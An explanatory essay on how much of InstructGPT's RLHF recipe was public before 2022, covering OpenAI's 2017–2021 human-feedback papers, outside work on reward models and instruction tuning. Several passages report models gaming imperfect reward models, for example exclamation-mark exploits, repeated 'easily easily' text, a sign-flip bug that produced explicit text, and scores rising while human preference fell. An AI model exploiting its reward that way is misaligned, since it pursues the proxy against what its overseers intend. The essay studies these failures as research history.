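# How much of InstructGPT's training recipe was already public or being developed elsewhere by early 2022

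## What InstructGPT was and what counterfactual disclosure means

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI made by training its earlier model, GPT-3, further on human writing and human judgments so that it would follow written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The paper is usually dated March 2022, when it reached a public preprint archive, but OpenAI had put the text on its own website on 27 January, the day Axios published *An AI to follow instructions* (2022).

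The InstructGPT paper became the standard reference for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly under a second model fitted to human judgments. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats InstructGPT's three-stage procedure as the canonical early recipe. Yet Ouyang and colleagues present their method as following two earlier OpenAI papers, from 2019 and 2020, and OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), described RLHF as "an existing technique". So it is not obvious how much the 2022 paper added to what rival laboratories already knew.

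### Why GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions

GPT-3 is a base model, which means OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the internet. A user types some text, called the prompt, and the model extends it one token at a time with whatever its training makes probable. It extends an instruction the same way it extends any other text.

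Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem*, gives an example from Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 may well produce similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. Leike told Axios that the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Such a request could easily come from a list of similar ones, so more requests are a reasonable continuation. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar example in French, where the prompt asks for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece and GPT-3 returns three more story requests instead of a story.

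GPT-3 did sometimes follow instructions, and its failures did not mean that it lacked the ability. In another example from Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of computer code with a set of multiple-choice options, but they note that it answers the same question about half the time. Experienced users learned to disguise their requests as unfinished documents. To get a simple summary, a user would paste in a passage, write that a second-grader had asked what it meant, and stop just after introducing a plain-language version, so that the summary was the most probable continuation. OpenAI likewise argued that its tuning "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because the process used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training and could therefore teach the model little that was new.

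Later and larger base models do the same. Lambert gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base model gives the right name, then continues with fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further, answers in two sentences and stops.

### The recipe, with one prompt carried through it

Take the moon-landing request again. OpenAI's procedure uses prompts like it in three different ways.

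The recipe begins with example answers. A labeler, a person OpenAI pays to write or judge answers, reads the request and writes a good reply, perhaps a few short sentences about a rocket, two astronauts and a walk on the Moon. Labelers do the same for thousands of other prompts. OpenAI then trains GPT-3 to predict the next token, as before, but now every text is a request followed by a suitable reply. This is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Afterwards, the model tends to reply to the moon prompt.

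Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one particular answer, token by token, but gives it no direct information about what makes one answer better than another or which answers to avoid. Lambert notes that RLHF provides both.

The next step therefore collects judgments. The SFT model writes several answers to the moon prompt, between four and nine in OpenAI's set-up. Suppose it writes four: one is accurate but full of terms like "lunar module", one is short and clear, one has the astronauts meeting aliens, and one digresses into the history of rocketry. A labeler ranks them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, each a judgment that one answer is better than another for the same prompt. OpenAI uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which is an SFT model altered to take a prompt and an answer and return a single number. Training raises the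 preferred answer's number relative to the other's. The finished reward model can score answers that no labeler has read.

In the last step, the model writes its own reply to the moon prompt, and the reward model scores it instead of a person. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less so. OpenAI repeats this over tens of thousands of prompts.

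Training against the reward model is risky because it only approximates the labelers' taste. If labelers happened to prefer cheerful answers for children, the reward model might give a high score to any answer full of exclamation marks, and PPO would steer the model toward writing them. OpenAI guards against this with a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the model's choices drift away from those of the SFT model it started as. The penalty's strength is adjustable. A weaker penalty lets the model move further from the SFT model to get a higher score, but it increases the risk of this kind of error.

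Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some standard academic tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing some ordinary next-token training into the PPO step (the pretraining mix, or PPO-ptx). Engineers can also repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of the improved model's outputs and training a new reward model, although most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT came from SFT models. In the example that Axios printed, InstructGPT's reply begins, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

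### Counterfactual disclosure

Counterfactual disclosure is the information a publication gave others beyond what they already knew or would soon have learned without it. An important, clear and widely read paper can still have little counterfactual disclosure if its readers had already learned its contents elsewhere.

A similar idea appears in the debate over whether to publish AI research that people could misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for the case in which an attacker would acquire the relevant knowledge even without the publication. They list three ways this could happen: the attacker could discover it independently, hear it from other attackers, or read it in another group's paper. A rival laboratory with no bad intentions could gain knowledge in the same ways. Shevlane and Dafoe advise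 researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ignore other groups' papers and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. But other groups' papers have to count in a historical assessment of what one paper changed.

The phrase "would soon have learned" makes timing relevant. One participant in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argued that in most of science and engineering, the main effect anything has is to make things happen sooner. On that view, the effect of a disclosure is how much sooner it let rivals reach RLHF, even if they would have reached it eventually, and five years would matter far more than a few months.

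The length of the delay depends on what one imagines away, and there are two candidates that people easily confuse.

*What would have differed without this paper?* This counterfactual removes only the InstructGPT paper, including the January copy, and, for simplicity, OpenAI's announcement, which appeared with it and describes the same work. Everything earlier stays, including OpenAI's previous papers, the early instruction-following models that its customers had been using for a year, and the people who had done the research. Some of those people had left OpenAI but would still have known about the work. The paper lists Amanda Askell, one of its authors, as already at Anthropic, a rival laboratory.

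*What would have differed without OpenAI's whole line of research on human feedback?* This counterfactual also removes everything OpenAI did on the subject from 2017 on, along with the experience its staff gained, but keeps other groups' work. Lambert traces the idea of learning a reward from human ratings back to an earlier system called TAMER, so researchers would still have had that idea to build on.

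An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A clockmaker's workshop spends five years on a new mechanism and publishes a pamphlet each year with drawings, tolerances and a list of mistakes to avoid. In the sixth year it publishes the plans of a complete clock. If only the sixth pamphlet were missing, a competent rival who had read the other five would build a similar clock four months later, so the plans disclosed little. If the workshop had done none of its six years of work, the rival would have to invent the mechanism, which might take a decade, so the research disclosed much. Both conclusions are true, and neither refutes the other, because the first is about the final plans and the second is about all six years of work.

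Both answers might be "little" if a second workshop had been developing the same mechanism in secret. Contributors can also each have a small effect but a large one together. *Shapley values* (2019), an essay on how to divide credit, uses the invention of calculus as its example. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, so the counterfactual impact of either man alone is zero. Yet calculus was valuable, and it would have arrived later if neither man had lived. For similar reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging AI research by the family of models and methods that will grow out of it, rather than narrowly by the details of a single paper.

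### What a paper can disclose

A publication can hand over several different goods, and a reader may need one of them while already owning the rest.

The most obvious thing a paper can disclose is a method, in this case ranking answers, fitting a reward model to the rankings, and training against that model. A reader who knows the method may still lack the details that make it work. For example, Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward model overfitted (it fitted its training examples too closely and judged new ones worse) when they shuffled all the comparisons together, but not when they processed all the comparisons from one prompt as a unit. Another team could spend weeks finding that out for itself.

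Describing a method does not give readers its data or code. A reader who learns that OpenAI trained on its customers' requests still does not have the requests. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that what matters most depends on the reader. Code helps less capable groups most, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper, and trained models help those who cannot afford the training. An original insight matters most to strong groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Publication has the greatest effect when readers are able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Missing code would therefore have been a small obstacle for a laboratory like Google's or DeepMind's.

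The last good is evidence that the method is worth its cost, and for a large laboratory this may be the scarcest. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* reached that view about GPT-3. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but seemed to be held back by not knowing how useful it would be. That judgment rests on case studies of base models and does not automatically apply to RLHF. Still, it means that finding every technical step in print before 2022 would not settle how much the InstructGPT paper disclosed.

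The recipe therefore has to come apart before anyone can date it. It has nine parts, and each may have a different earliest source.

| Part of the recipe | What it was in InstructGPT | Main kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons and reward model | Labelers rank answers; a model learns to score them | Method |
| PPO with KL penalty | Reinforcement learning raises the score, minus a deduction for drift | Method |
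| SFT as the start | Reinforcement learning begins from a model that already replies to requests | Method |
| Management of labelers | A screening test, written guidelines, a chat room for questions | Details |
| Breadth of tasks | One model for stories, brainstorming, questions, rewriting, summaries and more | Evidence |
| Prompts from real users | Requests that customers typed into OpenAI's test page, the Playground | Data |
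| Pretraining mix | Next-token training during PPO, to reduce the alignment tax | Details |
| Scale | Models up to the full size of GPT-3 | Evidence |
| Proof of commercial value | Tuned models as the default for paying customers | Evidence |

OpenAI needed a product to collect prompts from real users. People seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3 because it handled them badly, so OpenAI had no stock of instructions to train on. It asked labelers to write the first ones, trained an early model on them, and offered that model to customers in early 2021. The customers' requests then supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. A rival could copy this process from a description but would still need customers to supply the prompts.

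OpenAI also gave public evidence of the tuned models' commercial value by making them the default in its API, the paid service through which outside programmers use its models. According to Kahn, the API was the company's only commercial product in January 2022, so changing the default was a serious bet. Anyone with an account could see the change, with or without a paper. The models on sale were not quite the same as those in the paper. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had trained them on the same human feedback with a "slightly different training method", which it promised to describe later.

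## 2017 to 2021: OpenAI's published work on human feedback

OpenAI's first published work on reward models fitted to human comparisons used simulated robots and video games rather than language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that a few hours of human judgments could replace a hand-written scoring rule. Three of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, so DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, knew this part of the method from the start.

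### Comparisons for robots and Atari games

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula that measures how well an egg is scrambled. Having a person score everything the system does is impractical, because such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people to judge less than 1% of the behavior and trained a reward model to score the rest.

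Christiano and colleagues' system ran three processes at once. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot or game player to earn a high reward, as predicted by a reward model. Software picked pairs of video clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and a person marked which clip was better. The reward model learned to fit all the choices made so far. Christiano and colleagues compare its rewards to the Elo ratings of chess players. The gap between two clips' total rewards predicts how often a person will choose one over the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

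On eight simulated robotics tasks, a system trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons for each game. The system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because labelers rewarded any progress toward passing other cars. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behavior with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labor at the US minimum wage.

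"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) credits earlier researchers with using the same approach on much smaller problems, and describes its contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks. Two of its practical findings mattered later for language. People gave more consistent answers when they compared two clips than when they scored each clip. The method also often failed when all the comparisons came from the start of training. In Pong, a reward model trained that way sometimes captured only the value of not losing points, so the player kept the ball going in endless rallies without trying to score. The remedy was to keep collecting comparisons of the system's current behavior.

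### Language work outside OpenAI

University groups were training language systems on human ratings at about the same time. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) found that the five-star ratings eBay users gave to translations were too unreliable to learn from. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) then recruited university students to rate 800 translations more carefully. They trained a reward model on the ratings, used it for reinforcement learning, and gained more than one point on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. In their experiment, five-point ratings adjusted for each rater's habits worked better than comparisons. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao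 and colleagues (2019), working in Germany and Israel, trained a reward model on ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles and also used it for reinforcement learning. Of the two training methods they tried for the reward model, the one that generally worked better used pairs of summaries and the same formula as Christiano and colleagues. They released their code and the trained reward model.

The KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from the language model it started as, also came from outside OpenAI. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at MIT (2019) trained chatbots on signals such as the user's mood and the length of the conversation, and one of the rewards was for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the maximum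 length with near-nonsense. With it, the chatbot kept to plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. OpenAI's first language paper credits this work and a 2017 paper by Jaques and others as the source of its own penalty.

In the second counterfactual, where OpenAI did no research on human feedback, these projects would still have provided reward models for text and the KL penalty by the end of 2019. But the systems were small and specialized. Böhm and colleagues, for instance, used a pretrained language model to process the summaries but did not train it further, partly because they had few ratings.

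### OpenAI's first language models trained on comparisons

OpenAI took two years to extend its human feedback work from robots to language. Paul Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who had more confidence in language models, joined OpenAI that summer and started a larger team in 2018. The team had to build much of its own software because colleagues were still developing GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Some of the delay therefore came from waiting for better language models and tools, which a laboratory starting in 2020 would not have had to do.

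The team's first paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), contains most of the mathematics behind RLHF for language models. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), less than 1/200 the size of GPT-3. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labelers picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" continuation. In the other two, it summarized news articles or Reddit posts.

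For each prompt, GPT-2 wrote four answers and a labeler chose the best. Offering four answers instead of two made better use of the time the labeler spent reading the prompt. The team had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's answers changed.

The reward model began as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the score. Write s for the score of the answer the labeler chose, and s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the scores of the other three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

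loss = −log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)) ]

The fraction in brackets is the probability the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. A probability near 1 gives a loss near 0, and a small probability gives a large loss. (The formula in the paper lacks the minus sign, but minimizing the loss requires one.)

With only two answers, the fraction is exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s) turns it into

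1 / (1 + exp(−(s − s₁)))

This is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference between the two scores. The loss becomes −log σ(s − s₁), known as the logistic loss. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula in 2017, with each clip's score equal to the sum of its predicted rewards, and OpenAI's 2020 paper used it too.

Suppose the reward model scores the four answers to the moon-landing prompt, giving 2 to the short, clear answer, 1 to the one full of technical terms, 0 to the digression into rocketry and −1 to the one with aliens. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. If the labeler chose the clear answer, its probability under the reward model was 7.39/11.48, or 64%, and the loss is 0.44. If the labeler chose the alien answer, its probability was only 3% and the loss is 3.44, so training would raise that answer's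 score and lower the others. If the labeler had only the clear and technical answers to choose from and chose the clear one, the difference in scores is 1, the probability is 73% and the loss is 0.31. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities or losses, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled the finished reward model so that its scores averaged zero on the original model's answers.

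### The reward with its KL penalty

In the next stage GPT-2 writes new answers and the reward model scores them. The reward used for training is not the raw score r but

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability the tuned model assigns to the answer, ρ is the probability the original model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, log(π/ρ) is 0 and there is no penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the tuned model's answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, given here in nats.

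Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plain answer scores 2.0 and the tuned model is 20 times as likely as the original to write it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0. A second answer, full of exclamation marks, scores 2.5 because of a flaw in the reward model, but the tuned model is a million times as likely as the original to write it. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

| Illustrative answer | Score r | log(π/ρ) | R with β = 0.1 | R with β = 0.03 |
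|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.70 | 1.91 |
| Full of exclamation marks | 2.5 | 13.8 | 1.12 | 2.09 |

The plain answer scores higher than the exploit under the stronger penalty but lower under the weaker one. Ziegler and colleagues used both values of β, 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the two style tasks, software adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at a target of 10 nats for positive text and 6 for descriptive text.

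The formula also determines what a perfectly trained model would do. If one answer had a higher R than another, the model could gain by shifting some probability toward it, which would raise that answer's penalty. At the optimum every answer to a prompt therefore has the same R, and rearranging the equation gives

π is proportional to ρ × exp(r/β)

The ideal tuned model is therefore the original model with its probabilities reweighted in favor of high-scoring answers. An answer with zero probability in the original model keeps zero probability, however high it scores. To see how close training came to this ideal, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labelers with a program that rated how positive a text was, so that they knew the true reward. The model still fell well short of the ideal after two million practice answers, the number they used in their main experiments, but longer training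 largely closed the gap.

PPO raised R in small steps, using batches of 512 or 1,024 answers. When the team removed the penalty, the model soon wrote strings of repeated words, such as "easily easily easily!", that the reward model scored highly.

The team collected comparisons in two ways. In the offline version, labelers judged only answers from the original model, and the reward model then stayed fixed. In the online version, labelers kept judging new answers while PPO was running, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. This guards against the failure seen in Pong, because the reward model keeps learning about the kinds of answers the tuned model now writes.

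### Good style and copied summaries

Tuning worked well on the style tasks with little data. Labelers preferred continuations from a model tuned on 5,000 comparisons to those from the original model 86% of the time, and to those from a model trained against an automatic rating of positive sentiment 77% of the time. Neither increasing the number of comparisons to 20,000 nor collecting them during training clearly improved the results.

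For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries of Reddit posts to those written by people 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. Ziegler and colleagues called the models "smart copiers". They copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, although they did learn to skip greetings and other preamble.

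Copying made the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts, 26 from the copying model were accurate, compared with 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. The labelers had instructions to penalize false statements but not copying. Some may also have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy, which would have rewarded copying further. The reward model learned to predict the labelers' choices, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

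The labelers, hired through Scale AI, also often disagreed with the researchers. When picking the best of four answers, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labelers only about 38% to 46% of the time, depending on the task and the sample. Random picks would agree 25% of the time. Online collection made this harder to fix because Scale had to return judgments quickly, so poor work could enter the training data before anyone noticed it. Yet online collection seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the online model's Reddit summaries to the offline model's 64% of the time in the main results table, though the introduction gives 71%. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting comparisons in large batches and retraining between batches.

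"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" also reported smaller problems that other teams could then avoid. Using one network as both the reward model and the tuned model failed, because there were at most 60,000 human choices to learn from but two million practice answers. In one run, a coding mistake reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was rewarded for text that labelers would rate poorly. Labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and overnight the model learned to write only that kind of text, though still in fluent English.

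The 2019 paper also reports an early test of starting reinforcement learning from a supervised fine-tuned model. This part of the recipe was therefore public in 2019, though the evidence did not yet favor it. The model trained with both methods copied far less and scored highest on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written summaries. But it was often inaccurate, and labelers preferred the copying model 80% of the time on Reddit posts.

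### Better summaries through better data

Christiano took over the team after Irving left for DeepMind, and its next paper fixed most of these problems. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) concentrated on Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Every model now started from supervised fine-tuning on those summaries. Labelers compared two summaries at a time, and the team collected the comparisons in batches, as the earlier paper had suggested. The models were also larger, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

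In one change to PPO, Stiennon and colleagues gave the value function a separate network from the language model. The value function is a second model that estimates how much reward to expect, so that PPO can tell whether an answer did better or worse than usual. When the two models shared a network, the value function's early, inaccurate updates partly destroyed what the language model had learned in pretraining.

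The largest change was in how the researchers worked with labelers. They first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions. New labelers went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. For each comparison, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each summary before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed after reading it. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

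On a test set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because random choices between two summaries would agree half the time. But labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another, which had not been true before. The paper's appendix reproduces the labelers' instructions and describes the whole procedure, so a rival could have copied it in 2020.

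The results were much stronger. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred the 1.3 billion parameter model's summaries to the ones Reddit users had written for their own posts. For a model ten times larger but trained only on the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The 6.7 billion parameter model did better still, partly because it tended to write longer summaries, which cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered its figure by roughly five points, to about 65%.

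The improvement also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news, the 6.7 billion parameter model summarized them almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were much shorter. This was an early public sign that a model could learn something general from comparisons on one narrow task. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the method could work for any task in which people can compare outputs, such as dialogue and question answering.

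The researchers acknowledged a weakness in their comparison with supervised training. Labelers had spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, while the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Paying the same labelers to write good summaries might have closed some of the gap, but the team could not afford to test this.

### What happens when training goes too far

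Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a model against a reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained a series of models against an earlier version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked people to judge the summaries. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, the predicted scores kept rising but people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

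The same thing happened when they used ROUGE as the reward, but sooner and at a lower level of quality. For that comparison they used best-of-n sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The model writes n summaries and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. This moves the output only log n − (n−1)/n nats from the original model, or about 3.2 nats for the best of 64, while the final PPO models had moved 14 to 18 nats. Best-of-n sampling was therefore available from 2020 as a simple alternative to PPO for anyone with a reward model and enough compute to generate many answers.

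Another test found that the reward model undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked whether the reward model scored the new versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version only 63% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred it 76% of the time. Training a model against such a reward would encourage it to write summaries that are too long.

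The team also published figures useful for planning a similar project. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7 billion parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. That was a significant expense for a university group but a small one for Google or DeepMind.

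### Book summaries at the full size of GPT-3

In September 2021, four months before InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the method to whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021). A model summarized each section of a book, then summarized groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers could judge each step without reading the book. The training closely followed the 2020 paper, but the models were versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

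"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" (2021) used models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. The larger is the full size of GPT-3, so OpenAI had publicly shown that RLHF could run at that scale before the InstructGPT paper appeared. It had shown this only for book summarization, and the results were modest. Labelers who had read the books gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and on average the summaries were much worse than those written by people. Still, reinforcement learning clearly beat supervised training at 175 billion parameters, and by a wider margin than at 6 billion.

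Wu and colleagues also ran the test that the 2020 team could not afford. The same labelers wrote example summaries and made comparisons, so the two kinds of data were of similar quality. With 6 billion parameter models and short passages, training on 5,000 examples plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as training on 10,000 examples. But 10,000 of each worked significantly better than 20,000 examples, and making a comparison took a third as long as writing an example. This was evidence that reinforcement learning was worth the trouble if a laboratory collected examples first and switched to comparisons once the model was fairly good.

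### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published more than descriptions, but it released less with its largest models.

| Paper | Largest model | What it released |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Small networks for robots and games | Videos of the trained behavior |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 774 million parameters | Code for training the reward model and for tuning, in the offline version only; tuned models with 124 million parameters; some of the human labels |
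| Stiennon and colleagues | 6.7 billion (tuned with PPO) | Code for running the 1.3 billion parameter models; a model card describing them; 64,832 comparisons; evaluation data |
| Wu and colleagues | 175 billion | Samples of the model's summaries |

The 2019 code was a working example of the whole loop, from comparisons to PPO with a KL penalty, but it ran only with the smallest GPT-2. The 2020 release added a large set of carefully collected comparisons, enough for another group to train and test a reward model without hiring labelers. Nearly all of the comparisons concerned Reddit posts, and more than half of those posts came from one relationship forum. A group that wanted to build a general assistant would have had to collect its own prompts and comparisons.

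The gaps in the code would have mattered less to a large laboratory, because the 2019 and 2020 papers give learning rates, batch sizes and penalty strengths. Stiennon and colleagues also wrote that others could probably reproduce their results with a simpler procedure, since their own had changed many times during the project.

Christiano recalls that after the 2020 work the method seemed "production-ready", and that some members of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products, a step that none of these papers describes. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the 2020 and 2021 papers, came to lead that effort, which grew into a separate team.

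## 2021 to January 2022: instruction tuning and dialogue training without reinforcement learning

While OpenAI was applying RLHF to its products, other researchers were teaching models to follow instructions with supervised fine-tuning alone. Their method, instruction tuning, trains a model on a wide range of tasks phrased as written instructions, then tests it on kinds of tasks excluded from training. It required no reward model, and it required little new human writing because most of the data already existed. By October 2021, three groups had published results, and anyone could download a model trained this way.

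### How one dataset item becomes several instructions

Language researchers had spent years building datasets for narrow skills, such as translating sentences or judging whether a film review is favorable. A textual entailment dataset, for example, contains pairs of sentences, with a label for whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A model trained only on these labeled pairs learns to produce the label but doesn't learn to respond to requests, because the data contain no requests.

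Instruction tuning adds the request. A researcher writes a template, which is an instruction with blanks in it, and software fills the blanks from each item in the dataset. Take an invented item made of the sentences "The museum closes at noon on Sundays" and "The museum is open on Sunday evenings", with the label "contradiction". Three templates turn it into three training examples:

| Instruction | Answer the model learns to give |
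|---|---|
| If "The museum closes at noon on Sundays" is true, is it also true that "The museum is open on Sunday evenings"? | No |
| The museum closes at noon on Sundays. Can we conclude that the museum is open on Sunday evenings? Options: yes, no, impossible to tell. | No |
| Write a sentence that contradicts this one: "The museum closes at noon on Sundays." | The museum is open on Sunday evenings. |

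The wording in the first row comes from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained a model called T0 on templates for other kinds of task and tested it on the entailment templates. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google listed the possible answers after the question, as in the second row. They also wrote up to three templates per dataset that turned the task around, as in the third row.

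The training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, as in InstructGPT's first stage, but it uses answers that researchers had already collected for other purposes.

A model trained on one entailment dataset may do well on another because it has practiced entailment rather than because it can follow instructions. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped their datasets by type of task and counted an entailment dataset as unseen only if the training had included no entailment datasets. For that test they also removed the paraphrase datasets from training, since deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar skill.

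### Three tests on unseen tasks

The earliest of the three projects was Natural Instructions, a dataset from two universities and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*. Google's FLAN model followed five months later, and T0 a month after that.

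| | Natural Instructions | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | April 2021 | September 2021 | October 2021 |
| Largest tuned model | 140 million parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion |
| Data | 61 tasks from 9 datasets, with 193,000 examples | 62 datasets in 12 groups | 62 datasets in 12 groups, 39 of them used to train the main model |
| Held out | 12 tasks in the main test; a whole category or dataset in others | One group at a time, with a separate model for each test | Four whole groups, with one model for all tests |
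| Against GPT-3 | Ahead by 32 to 24, but behind by 35 to 44 with shorter instructions | Ahead on 20 of 25 datasets | Equal or ahead on 9 of 11 datasets |
| Released | The dataset and code | Code for loading the training data | Models, prompts and the tool for writing prompts |

Mishra and colleagues collected the instructions that researchers had given to the crowdworkers who built the nine datasets, rather than using templates. These instructions were much longer than templates and included a definition of the task, things to avoid, and good and bad examples with reasons. Building a dataset usually took several steps, such as writing a question, answering it and inventing a plausible wrong answer, and the team made each step a separate task.

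Their model, a version of Facebook's BART, was less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3. When trained with instructions, it scored 32 out of 100 on unseen tasks, compared with 13 when trained without them. The scores are from ROUGE, which measures overlap with human-written text. Adding more training tasks improved the results only for models trained with instructions. But even with instructions, the model scored far below separate models trained on each task, which averaged 66.

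Mishra and colleagues' model outscored GPT-3 by 32 to 24 when the instructions included bad examples, but when they removed those examples, GPT-3 led by 44 to 35. GPT-3 apparently handled the bad examples poorly. The version of GPT-3 they tested may not have been the base model. The 2022 revision of the paper calls it "davinci-instruct", which suggests one of the early instruction-following models OpenAI was offering to customers. If so, outside researchers could measure what those models did without knowing how OpenAI had trained them.

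Google's FLAN was the first of the three to approach GPT-3's size. The comparison in the table is zero-shot, meaning that neither model's prompt included solved examples. FLAN also beat GPT-3 on 10 datasets when GPT-3's prompt did include them. These counts come from a 2022 revision and use the template that worked best for FLAN on a separate validation set, where one was available.

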